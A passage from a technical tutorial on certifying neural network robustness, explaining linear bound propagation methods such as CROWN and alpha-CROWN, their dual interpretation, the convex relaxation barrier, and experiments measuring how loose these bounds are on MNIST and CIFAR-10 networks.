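1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output by a line in its own z. If its coefficient is positive, use the lower line, and if it is negative, use the upper line. Either choice can only make the sum smaller.
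3. Replace each z by its formula in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function a·x′ + d that lies below the margin at every x′ in the perturbation set.
5. Minimise this function over the set. For an ℓ∞ ball around x the minimum is a·x + d − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

Dependencies between neurons are kept until step 3, where shared inputs can cancel. Step 5 needs no search because it uses the formula for a linear classifier from the first section.

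For an ℓ2 ball, the bracket in step 5 becomes the Euclidean length of a. The method still loses accuracy there, because it draws each ReLU's lines over a separate range. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such lines must also hold for combinations of values that the ball can't produce. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, that is about 55 times as far.

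We need l and u for every neuron to draw the lines. In the first layer, intervals give these exactly for an ℓ∞ ball. For a neuron in a later layer, we treat its z as the margin and run the same five steps to get l, then repeat them for −z to get u. We therefore work through the layers from first to last, with a backward pass for each one.

### Linear bounds on the two-neuron network

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line for both neurons is z/2 + 1. The margin is c − h1 − h2, so both coefficients are negative and we use the upper line twice:

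m ≥ c − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = c − 2 − (z1 + z2)/2.

Now substitute z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The x2 terms cancel, which leaves

m ≥ c − 2 − x1.

Since x1 is at most 1, **the linear bound is c − 3**, which closes half the gap between the interval bound and the true minimum. The rest of the gap remains because the upper lines overestimate the neurons' outputs. At (1, 0), for example, each neuron outputs 1 but its upper line gives 1.5.

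The table shows the three worst margins for different values of c.

| c | True worst margin | Linear bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

At c = 4.5 both methods certify the network, and at c = 3.5 only the linear method does. At c = 2.5 neither does, although the network is robust.

We can also fix c and ask for the largest ball that each method certifies. With radius ε in place of 1, the true worst margin is c − 2ε, while the linear method gives a lower bound of c − 3ε and intervals give c − 4ε. For c = 1, the network is robust at any radius below 1/2, the linear method certifies any radius below 1/3, and intervals certify any radius below 1/4. In larger networks the lines change with ε in complicated ways, so Zhang and colleagues find the largest certified radius by binary search, recomputing all the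 bounds at each trial value.

### Why the bound covers every attack

At c = 3.5, the calculation above shows that the margin is at least 1.5 − x1 at every point of the square. Since x1 is at most 1, the margin is at least 0.5. This bound holds whether an attacker searches the square by following gradients, at random, or by a method not yet invented, because each step of the calculation is an inequality that holds for all inputs in the set. The steps of interval propagation also hold for all inputs in the set.

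Zero gradients can stop PGD, but the bounds don't use the network's gradient at any particular input. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 can also stop PGD, but in exact arithmetic it multiplies the lower bound by 1,000 and leaves its sign unchanged.

Testing more points can't replace this argument. Singh and colleagues note that even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images to try, or about 10²³⁶. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight on which ten 200-step runs of PGD found no error at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation in the same set that made the network classify the image as a two.

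A certificate covers only the inputs in the perturbation set. If the set is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the certificate does not cover an image in which any pixel has changed by more than ε, so it covers a rotated image only if the rotation keeps every pixel within that limit.

### Choosing the lower slope

Bounding the margin c − h1 − h2 required no lower line, so the value of α did not affect the result. If one sign changes, so that the margin is c + h1 − h2, the true worst value is again c − 2, at (1, −1), where h1 = 0 and h2 = 2. Interval bounds give this value exactly, since h1 is at least 0 and h2 is at most 2.

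The linear method uses the lower line αz1 for h1 and the upper line z2/2 + 1 for h2. After substitution,

m ≥ c − 1 + (α − ½)x1 + (α + ½)x2.

Over the square, the minimum of the right-hand side is c − 1 − |α − ½| − (α + ½). For any α between 0 and 0.5, this equals c − 2, the exact answer. Above 0.5 it falls steadily, reaching c − 3 at α = 1, which is worse than the interval bound. A linear bound can therefore be looser than an interval bound. Since both are valid, a verifier can compute both and keep the larger.

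Zhang and colleagues set α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Singh and colleagues also minimise this area. In the example u = |l|, so the two slopes tie. CROWN uses α = 1 and gets c − 3, while DeepPoly uses α = 0 and gets c − 2. At c = 2.5, this choice determines whether the method certifies the network.

Always choosing a slope of 0 can give a loose bound. Suppose the network has a third neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2), which is never off because its input lies between 0 and 4, and the margin is c + h1 − h3. Then α = 1 gives the exact worst margin, c − 2, while α = 0 gives c − 4. The best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron, which a rule based only on l and u ignores.

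The area rule still does better on average than Fast-Lin, an earlier method that always makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. On two networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues found that the area rule increased the average certified radius by 19% to 26% over Fast-Lin.

### Optimising the slopes

Every slope α in [0, 1] gives a valid bound, so we can search for the values that give the best one. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this with gradients, in a method now known as α-CROWN. The method computes the lower bound and its gradient with respect to all the slopes, moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any slope that leaves [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint.

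For the margin c + h1 − h2, suppose we start at α = 1 with a step size of 0.2. The bound is c − 3 and its gradient is −2, so α moves to 0.6 and the bound rises to c − 2.2. The next step moves α to 0.2, where the bound is c − 2 and the gradient is zero.

This is the same kind of search as PGD, but if it stops too soon, the bound is still sound, though looser than it could have been.

In a deep network, the slopes in early layers also affect l and u for later neurons. Better slopes narrow the range between l and u, which moves the later lines closer to the ReLU. Xu and colleagues could therefore sometimes get tighter bounds than a linear program that uses the best lines for fixed l and u. Both methods solve the same general optimisation problem, which the next section covers.

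Optimising α does not improve the bound on the original margin, c − h1 − h2, because that bound contains no lower lines. It stays at c − 3, so the network with c = 2.5 remains undecided. Further progress requires another method, such as splitting the perturbation set into cases. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a widely used verifier that starts from a linear lower bound and splits the set whenever the bound's minimum is inconclusive.

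### What the bounds cost

Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses two matrix-vector products per layer, one for the centres of the intervals and one for their radii, so it takes about as much computation as running the network twice. For k layers of n neurons, that is about 2kn² multiplications.

The linear method needs far more computation because it runs a backward pass for every hidden neuron. Bounding one neuron takes up to about kn² operations, and there are kn neurons, so the total grows as k²n³. With seven layers of 1,024 neurons, this is about 50 billion operations, compared with 15 million for IBP. Zhang and colleagues needed about 17 seconds per image on one processor core to find a certified ℓ∞ radius for a CIFAR-10 network of that size.

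CROWN and DeepPoly use fixed slopes, so extra running time cannot improve their results, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) points out. α-CROWN can use extra time to optimise the slopes, but the improvement may be small. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, ran it on a six-layer network with 100 digit images. The initial slopes certified 27 images in 16 seconds. Optimising them took 53 minutes on four processor cores and raised the count to 33. Graphics processors make the optimisation much faster, and Xu and colleagues report that it can take a tenth or a hundredth of the time needed to solve a linear program.

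Memory is often the tighter limit on graphics processors. In one test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons had about 4 GB of weights. Running CROWN on that network with a batch of 2,048 inputs took almost 27 GB of memory.

### Other activation functions

Neither method is specific to ReLU. IBP can handle any increasing function by applying it to the two endpoints of the input interval. The endpoints are not enough for some newer functions that decrease before they increase, such as GELU, which is common in language models. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It is about −0.05 at z = −2 and 0 at z = 0, but falls to about −0.17 in between, so the output range for the interval [−2, 0] has to include that minimum.

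The linear method requires one line above the function and one below it between l and u. The S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh are convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. If the range lies on one side of zero, Zhang and colleagues use the chord between the endpoints for one line and a tangent for the other. If the range includes zero, they draw each line from one endpoint so that it is tangent to the curve on the other side of zero, and find the tangent point by binary search. This added about 20% to the running time.

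Designing such lines by hand for each new function is laborious, especially if the slopes must be adjustable. Kern and colleagues found a general method. The upper line for a function f can have any slope s, and its intercept is the largest value of f(z) − sz between l and u. This keeps the line above f on that interval for every s, so a gradient search can adjust the slope without making the bound unsound. The lower line uses the smallest value in the same way. For a ReLU on [−2, 2] with s = ½, the largest value is 1, so the upper line is again z/2 + 1.

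For sigmoid and tanh, this largest value has an exact formula. For functions without one, Kern and colleagues enclose f between two chains of straight segments, using a known limit on the steepness of f. They build the chains once and use them in place of f at every step of the search.

They compared their method with α-CROWN on 100 images from each dataset, with ε = 8/255 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. Swish, Mish and LiSHT are other smooth activation functions that are not increasing everywhere.

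| Activation and data | PGD found no error | Certified by α-CROWN | Certified by Kern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU, MNIST | 92 | 70 | 75 |
| Swish, MNIST | 86 | 47 | 76 |
| Mish, MNIST | 92 | 6 | 66 |
| LiSHT, MNIST | 95 | 9 | 86 |
| GELU, CIFAR-10 | 60 | 14 | 21 |
| LiSHT, CIFAR-10 | 56 | 0 | 0 |

The largest gains are for Mish and LiSHT on MNIST. α-CROWN has no lines designed for many of the newer functions, so it breaks them into simpler operations and bounds each one, which adds error at every operation. It has its own lines for GELU, and the difference there is small. On the sigmoid network mentioned above, both methods certified 33 images when the new method used the exact formula. With GELU on CIFAR-10, even the better method certified only 21 of the 60 images on which PGD had found no error. With LiSHT, it certified none of the 56.

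## The single optimisation problem behind relaxation methods

Interval propagation, CROWN and DeepPoly all compute lower bounds on the minimum of the same relaxed optimisation problem, which Salman and colleagues set out in general form. None of these methods can give a bound above the minimum of the tightest version of this problem, which is why some robust networks stay uncertified however carefully we choose the lines that bound each activation function.

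### Relaxing the exact problem

Write x′ for the altered input, z for the values the neurons receive and h for the values they output. To find the worst margin, we minimise it over all x′, z and h that satisfy three conditions:

1. x′ lies in the perturbation set.
2. In every layer, z = Wh + b, where h is the output of the layer before (or x′ itself in the first layer).
3. Every neuron satisfies h = σ(z), where σ is its activation function.

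The first two conditions define a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, because an ε-ball is convex and the second condition is linear. Any local minimum of a linear quantity on a convex set is also a global minimum, so standard solvers can find it efficiently. The third condition makes the set non-convex. For ReLU, (−2, 0) and (2, 2) both lie on the graph, but the point halfway between them, (0, 1), does not.

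The relaxed problem replaces the third condition by

**g(z) ≤ h ≤ G(z),**

where g is convex, G is concave, and σ lies between them for every z from l to u, the neuron's pre-activation bounds. The region between g and G is convex and contains the graph of σ. Every real run of the network still satisfies the new conditions, so the relaxed minimum is at most the true one and gives a sound bound. It may be lower than the true minimum because the relaxed conditions also admit combinations of x′, z and h that the network never produces.

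As with CROWN, we get l and u by solving the same problem with each neuron's z in place of the margin. Salman and colleagues note that a practical network can have millions of neurons, and so millions of these subproblems. This is why most methods compute a quick approximate solution.

### The best pair of functions

The best g is the greatest convex function that is at most σ between l and u, and the best G is the smallest concave function that is at least σ there. The region between them is the convex hull of σ's graph over that interval, the smallest convex set that contains the graph, so no other valid pair leaves a smaller region.

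For an unstable ReLU, g is ReLU itself, because ReLU is already convex. G is the straight line between the endpoints (l, 0) and (u, u). The region is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, had already used this triangle, written as three constraints:

**h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).**

With these constraints and an ℓ∞ ball, the relaxed problem is a linear program (LP). Other activation functions can give curved regions. For tanh over a range that includes zero, the best upper and lower functions each consist of a straight segment and a piece of the tanh curve, so the relaxed problem is convex but not linear.

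Ehlers also gave constraints for max-pooling, where a neuron outputs the largest of its inputs, but Salman and colleagues point out that these are not the tightest possible. For two inputs between 0 and 1, for example, Ehlers's upper constraint only requires the output to be at most the sum of the inputs, so it allows an output of 2 when both inputs are 1.

In the two-neuron network, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the triangles give h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1. Adding these and substituting for z gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The linear program reaches this value at the point (1, 0), where z1 and z2 are both 1 and the triangles allow both outputs to be 1.5, whereas both are 1 in the real network. **The full linear program therefore also gives c − 3**, even though it uses all three sides of every triangle and exact pre-activation bounds.

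### Where each method fits

Two choices define a method: the functions g and G, and how thoroughly it solves the resulting problem.

Interval propagation uses the constants g = ReLU(l) and G = ReLU(u). Because these don't depend on z, the method discards information about which inputs neurons share. Salman and colleagues describe a family of methods between interval propagation and CROWN. Each method substitutes back through k layers and then computes numerical bounds. Interval propagation is the case k = 1.

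Fast-Lin and DeepZ, two methods from 2018, use parallel lines with slope u/(u − l), which are z/2 and z/2 + 1 in the example. CROWN and DeepPoly keep the same upper line but replace the lower one with αz. Because all four methods use only one line on each side, they can use the substitution from the previous section instead of a solver.

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived the same bounds in 2018 from the dual problem explained below. Salman and colleagues showed that Wong and Kolter's algorithm gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin if the lines are parallel, and as CROWN if it uses CROWN's lower slopes.

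| Method | g and G for an unstable ReLU | How it finds the bound | Tightness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0 and u | One layer at a time | Usually the loosest | About two runs of the network |
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ | Parallel lines | Linear substitution | Usually tighter than intervals | Grows with the square of the number of layers |
| Wong and Kolter (2018) | Parallel lines | One backward pass through the dual for each bound | Same as Fast-Lin | Same as Fast-Lin |
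| CROWN, DeepPoly | Lower slope 0 or 1, chosen by area | Linear substitution | Usually tighter than parallel lines | Same as Fast-Lin |
| α-CROWN | Lower slope found by search | Repeated substitution and gradient steps | Can match the linear program | About one full computation of the bounds per step |
| Linear program for the margin only | Triangle | LP solver, with l and u from a cheaper method | Best for those l and u | One linear program per rival class |
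| Full linear program | Triangle | LP solver for every l, every u and the margin | Best of all these methods | Also two linear programs per hidden neuron |

CROWN and DeepPoly share a row because they differ only in how they break ties between slopes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports that T gradient steps in α-CROWN require T full backward passes.

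### The dual view

We can also bound a minimisation problem from below without solving it, by dropping some of the constraints and adding a penalty for violating them. The penalty per unit of violation is called a multiplier.

In the example, the upper sides of the triangles are the constraints h1 − z1/2 − 1 ≤ 0 and h2 − z2/2 − 1 ≤ 0. Give both the same multiplier λ ≥ 0 and add them to the margin:

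c − h1 − h2 + λ(h1 − z1/2 − 1) + λ(h2 − z2/2 − 1).

In every real run of the network, the terms in brackets are zero or negative, so this expression is at most the true margin. We can now forget the two constraints and minimise the expression over simple ranges, with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] and h1 and h2 in [0, 2]. The result is a valid lower bound on the margin for any λ we choose. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, the expression simplifies to

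c − 2λ − λx1 − (1 − λ)(h1 + h2),

and its minimum depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | c − 4 |
| 0.5 | c − 3.5 |
| 1 | c − 3 |
| 1.5 | c − 4.5 |

With λ = 0 we ignore the triangles and get the interval bound. With λ = 1 the outputs h1 and h2 cancel, and we get the linear bound. Raising λ above 1 makes the bound worse again.

The search for the best multipliers is the dual problem, and the original minimisation is the primal problem. The dual is convenient for certification because we can stop the search at any time and still have a sound bound. If we stop a primal search early, the best value so far may be above the relaxed minimum, so we can't use it as a lower bound.

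### One backward pass supplies the multipliers

With one line above and one line below each neuron, no search is necessary. Suppose we put no limits on h and z apart from these lines. If any multiple of h or z were left in the expression, we could make it as negative as we liked. The multipliers therefore have to cancel every h and z, and this fixes them one layer at a time:

1. Start the bound at the constant term of the margin. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, set λ to minus the coefficient of its output in the margin.
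2. If λ is positive, use the neuron's upper line, and if it is negative, use the lower line. Multiply λ by the slope of that line to get μ, and subtract λ times its intercept from the bound.
3. Subtract μ·b from the bound, where b is the layer's constants, and compute Wᵀμ. In a deeper network, this is λ for the previous layer, and we return to step 2.
4. At the input, subtract the largest value of (Wᵀμ)·x′ over the perturbation set.

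In the example, the bound starts at c. Both outputs have coefficient −1, so λ = (1, 1). The upper lines have slope ½ and intercept 1, so μ = (½, ½) and we subtract 1 + 1 = 2 for the intercepts. The constants b are zero. The rows of W are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so Wᵀμ = (½ + ½, ½ − ½) = (1, 0). The largest value of x1 on the square is 1, so we subtract another 1, and **the bound is c − 2 − 1 = c − 3**.

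These are the same operations as in CROWN's substitution, in different notation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* compares them with backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients. The backward pass uses the slope of a line where backpropagation uses the derivative of the activation function, and it takes about as long.

The lower slope α is also a multiplier. A triangle has two lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Multiplying h ≥ z by α and h ≥ 0 by 1 − α, then adding them, gives h ≥ αz. Choosing α between 0 and 1 therefore means choosing two nonnegative multipliers that sum to 1. Xu and colleagues point out that this is why α-CROWN with the best slopes gives the same bound as the linear program with the same l and u. For the margin c + h1 − h2, the slope search in the previous section reached c − 2, which is also the value of the linear program.

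### Two theorems and a ceiling

One might hope to get a better bound by working with the dual, but Salman and colleagues proved two theorems that rule this out.

No dual bound can exceed the minimum of the relaxed primal problem. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that the best dual bound equals that minimum, provided g and G have limited steepness between l and u. Solving the dual can be faster than solving the primal, but its best bound is no tighter. Textbook proofs of such results usually assume Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies the inequality constraints strictly. A relaxed network may have no such point. For example, if a neuron always receives z = −1 but we only know that z is between −1 and 1, the triangle's constraints force h to be 0. Salman and colleagues therefore proved the equality without Slater's condition.

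Theorem 4.2 covers a dual that Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues proposed in 2018. They skipped the relaxation and put multipliers directly on the exact condition h = σ(z). According to the theorem, the best bound from this dual is the same as the one from the relaxed problem with the best g and G, even though the exact problem has a higher minimum than the relaxed one. The theorem applies when no two outputs of an activation layer share an input, as with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling over separate windows.

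The multipliers separate the neurons, so we can minimise each neuron's term, μz − λσ(z), on its own over z between l and u. This term is a linear function of the point (z, σ(z)) on the graph of σ, and a linear function has the same minimum on a set as on its convex hull. For a ReLU, the hull of the graph is the triangle, so replacing the ReLU with its triangle does not change the dual of the exact problem.

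We can check this on the example. With λ = 1 and μ = ½, each neuron contributes z/2 − ReLU(z), which has a minimum of −1, at both z = −2 and z = 2. The rest of the expression is c − (z1 + z2)/2 = c − x1, which is at least c − 1. The minimum of the total is again c − 3, and no other multipliers give a larger value.

The **convex relaxation barrier** is the minimum of the relaxed problem when every neuron has the best g and G and the tightest l and u that this relaxation can provide. No method in the table can prove a larger lower bound on the margin. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) notes that α-CROWN can reach the barrier but, like interval propagation and CROWN, cannot exceed it. In the example the barrier is c − 3, so none of these methods can certify a network with c between 2 and 3, although every such network is robust.

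"Best" here means best for each activation function separately. The convex hull of all possible runs of the whole network would give the exact worst margin, but finding this hull is no easier than solving the original problem (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*).

### Why a linear program can lose to α-CROWN

An LP solver finds the exact minimum of the relaxed problem, but α-CROWN can sometimes give a tighter bound because it adjusts l and u as it runs. An LP solver can't do this because the slope u/(u − l) multiplies z, so the constraint would no longer be linear if l and u were also variables. Their values must therefore be fixed beforehand, and they usually come from a faster method.

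We can see the effect by adding a second hidden layer with one neuron to the example. The neuron receives z3 = 2 + h1 − h2, and the margin becomes c − ReLU(z3). The true range of z3 is 0 to 4, so the worst margin is c − 4.

With a lower slope of 1 in the first layer, CROWN bounds z3 between −1 and 5, so the upper side of the triangle is 5(z3 + 1)/6. The linear program correctly limits z3 to at most 4, but at z3 = 4 the triangle still allows an output of 25/6, so the bound is about c − 4.17. If α-CROWN lowers the first-layer slopes to ½ or less, the range of z3 becomes 0 to 4. The neuron is then always on and needs no relaxation, so the bound is c − 4.

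A joint search of this kind chooses every slope to tighten the final bound. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the best slopes for the final bound may not give the tightest ranges for intermediate neurons. Joint optimisation is now standard in α,β-CROWN, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), a report on the field's annual contest.

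None of this breaks the barrier, because a narrower range always gives a smaller triangle, and the full linear program already computes the tightest range the relaxation allows for every neuron. α-CROWN can therefore give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses looser ranges, but not tighter bounds than the full one.

### Too large a set, or too weak a line

Chiu and colleagues distinguish two sources of looseness in bound propagation. Geometric loss arises when a method replaces the set of reachable pre-activations with a larger set. Functional loss arises when the linear bound is weaker than necessary over that larger set.

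In the two-neuron network, the reachable pairs (z1, z2) form a diamond, but the methods in the table use linear bounds that hold on the whole square around it. The lowest value of −h1 − h2 on the square is −4, at the corner (2, 2). The linear bound, −(z1 + z2)/2 − 2, has the same minimum there, so there is no functional loss. But no input reaches that corner. If the bound only has to hold on the diamond, we can raise it by 1, to −(z1 + z2)/2 − 1. The lower bound on the margin then becomes c − 2, which is exact, so the whole gap is geometric loss.

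The margin c + h1 − h2 gives an example of functional loss. The minimum of h1 − h2 on the square is −2. With CROWN's lower slope of 1, the linear bound is z1 − z2/2 − 1, whose minimum on the square is −4. A slope of 0 raises that minimum to −2, which removes the functional loss. Chiu and colleagues show that there is always a slope that removes it, so α-CROWN can eliminate functional loss over its box but not geometric loss.

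Geometric loss matters most for ℓ2 balls, for the reason given in the previous section. The earlier SDP-CROWN also required z to lie in an axis-aligned ellipsoid. This reduces geometric loss but can introduce functional loss, because the method keeps α-CROWN's slopes even though different slopes may suit the smaller set. The 2026 method uses the exact shape that a layer's weights produce from the preceding ellipsoid, and also optimises the slopes. On a normally trained MNIST network with an ℓ2 radius of 0.15, α-CROWN certified 3% of the images, SDP-CROWN 42% and the 2026 method 69%. PGD found no error on 98% of the images.

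### What gets past the ceiling

The barrier applies to methods that relax one activation at a time, as a function of its own z, over a range that holds for the whole perturbation set. A method can get past it by dropping any of these restrictions.

**Constraints on several neurons.** In the example, the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 holds on the whole diamond and gives the exact bound, c − 2. The neurons' separate triangle constraints don't imply it, even combined, because it depends on which values of z1 and z2 can occur together.

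**Constraints on a neuron and its inputs.** Tjandraatmadja and colleagues still relax one neuron at a time, but as a function of all its inputs and not just their weighted sum. In the example, x1 is at most 1, so z1 is at most 1 + x2. Since 1 + x2 is never negative, h1 ≤ 1 + x2 as well. Similarly, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which is again exact. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such constraints, but a verifier can add them as needed, because finding one that the current solution violates takes only linear time.

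**Semidefinite relaxations.** Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, used the same two neurons to show that their method can give a tighter bound than the linear program. They describe ReLU by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, and treat every product of two variables as a new variable. A condition on the matrix of all these products links the neurons. On our square, this gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41, compared with 3 for the linear program. The semidefinite relaxation can also be looser. For a single neuron with z between −1 and 3, it allows an output of up to about 1.62 at z = 1, while the triangle allows at most 1.5.

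**Case splitting.** If we split a neuron into on and off cases, it needs no relaxation in either. The true set of behaviours is a union of pieces and need not be convex, so a single convex set containing it may also include points in the gaps between the pieces. Splitting both neurons in the example gives the four cases from the first section and the exact bound.

**Bounds computed by assuming the claim is false.** Ehlers's method can also pass the barrier, because it includes the property under test when it computes l and u. Take c = 2.5 and suppose some input has a margin of zero or less, so that h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5. The triangles give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, so x1 is at least 0.5, and therefore z1 and z2 are at least −0.5. With l = −0.5 and u = 2, the upper sides become 0.8z + 0.4, which gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4. This contradicts the assumption, so no such input exists and the network is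 robust. The barrier does not apply because the new range is valid only for inputs that would break the claim, not for the whole square.

### Joint constraints have a ceiling too

Considering more neurons at once can make a relaxation more precise, but there is still a limit to its precision. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) studied the strongest possible relaxation that handles one layer at a time, taking all the neurons in the layer together, in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. This relaxation is exact for a network like our example, with one hidden layer and a linear output, but they showed that it can be inexact once there is another hidden layer.

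In one example, the first layer has two outputs, h1 and h2, which can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). Any convex relaxation of that layer must include the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |h1 − 1| + |h2 − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every point the first layer can reach. The relaxation's lower bound is therefore at least 1 below the true minimum, and multiplying the output weights by a large constant makes this error arbitrarily large.

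Relaxing several layers together does not guarantee an exact result. Mao and colleagues proved that even a method that handles 99% of the layers as one block is inexact for some network. Their construction inserts layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, so that no block contains both of the parts that would have to be relaxed together. Only a method that relaxes all of a network's layers together is exact for every network. Mao and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

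Mao and colleagues also found two ways around this universal barrier. One is to rewrite the network as an equivalent one that the relaxation can bound exactly, but their general construction requires the exact answer in advance. The other is to split the problem into cases. In the worst case, a stronger relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation, and it can need exponentially fewer. They conclude that a complete verifier cannot rely on convex relaxation alone and should use it inside a search such as branch-and-bound.

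## How loose the bounds are on networks not trained for certification

For the two-neuron network, the best relaxation of single neurons fails to certify every robust case with c between 2 and 3. To measure this gap on real images, Salman and colleagues solved the tightest linear program in their framework for a range of small networks and compared the results with an attack and an exact search. For networks with standard or adversarial training, the linear program often failed to certify many images that the exact search proved robust.

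### A linear program for every neuron

The networks classified MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. Some had standard training, some had adversarial training with PGD, and some had certified training, with Wong and Kolter's bound as part of the loss.

The full linear program needs bounds on every hidden neuron, and computing these bounds takes further linear programs. Salman and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons requires roughly 10,000 of them per image. At ten seconds each, ten images would take one processor 11 days. The whole study ran about 100 million linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time.

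Salman and colleagues compared the linear program with Wong and Kolter's bound, which takes less computation and which they call greedy. They used a mixed-integer program for the exact search, with a variable that is 1 if an unstable neuron is on and 0 if it is off. They stopped this search after an hour, so it did not reach an answer for every image.

The table shows some of the MNIST results as percentages of the test set. The networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons, except the one marked "wide", which has a single hidden layer of 500.

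| Training | ε | Clean error | Broken by PGD | Robust error, from exact search | Not certified by the linear program | Not certified by the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.02 | 2.05 | 10.06 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Standard | 0.03 | 2.05 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Standard | 0.05 | 2.05 | 53.37 | 53.37 to 94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
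| Adversarial, wide | 0.1 | 4.18 | 11.51 | 14.36 to 30.81 | 60.14 | 67.50 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.09 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

### What happened to the undecided images

For the standard network at ε = 0.03, PGD found adversarial perturbations for 2,037 of the 10,000 MNIST test images and the linear program certified 3,430, which left 4,533 undecided. Exact search certified 1,703 of these, found adversarial perturbations for only six, and ran out of time on the remaining 2,824.

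PGD and the linear program left 4,863 images undecided on the wide adversarially trained network. Of these, exact search certified 2,933, found adversarial examples for 285 and left 1,645 undecided. PGD had therefore missed errors on at least 2.85% of the test set, and the linear program had failed to certify more than ten times as many robust images.

For the network with certified training, the search determined whether each image has an adversarial example, so we can measure both errors exactly. PGD missed 106 images that have adversarial examples, and the linear program failed to certify 279 that have none. PGD's error was still the smaller one, but both were small.

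For the standard network at ε = 0.03, solving the linear program exactly certified 10 percentage points more images than the greedy bound. The gap between the greedy bound and PGD was 55 points, so 22 years of computing closed less than a fifth of it on this network. A faster solver for the same relaxation could not have closed the rest.

The gap also depends strongly on ε. As ε rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the standard network's accuracy under PGD falls from 90% to 47%, while the share of images that the linear program certifies falls from 74% to 2%. Even exact search certifies only 6% at ε = 0.05.

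### Certified radii on ten images

In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues used binary search over ε to bound the largest radius at which each image is robust. PGD gave an upper bound and the relaxations gave lower bounds. They tested only ten images from each dataset because the linear program was slow.

For MNIST networks with standard or adversarial training, the radius from PGD was generally 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. The table shows the average radii for two sizes of network, both with 100 neurons per layer. The last column is the ratio of these averages.

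| Hidden layers | Training | Certified by the linear program | Broken by PGD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 0.016 | 0.028 | 1.8 |
| 2 | Adversarial | 0.044 | 0.081 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Certified | 0.085 | 0.118 | 1.4 |
| 9 | Standard | 0.014 | 0.031 | 2.2 |
| 9 | Adversarial | 0.025 | 0.095 | 3.7 |
| 9 | Certified | 0.074 | 0.104 | 1.4 |

With seven more layers, the ratio doubled for adversarial training and rose a little for standard training, but it did not change for certified training. Ten images are too few to estimate the ratios precisely. Part of each gap may also come from PGD missing the worst perturbations, since nobody ran an exact search on the nine-layer networks.

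On CIFAR-10, the ratios were mostly between 1.5 and 2. Certified training didn't reduce them, possibly because it covered only ε = 8/255 (about 0.03), while the certified radii of the networks trained this way were between 0.05 and 0.09. On all four architectures, these networks had larger ratios than those with adversarial training, although most of their certified radii were larger too.

Salman and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights, and the radii again typically differed by a factor of two to three. Loose bounds therefore arise even without standard training, and we should expect them unless training tightens them.

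### Why the bounds are loose

Salman and colleagues name three possible sources of looseness, though they do not measure how much each contributes.

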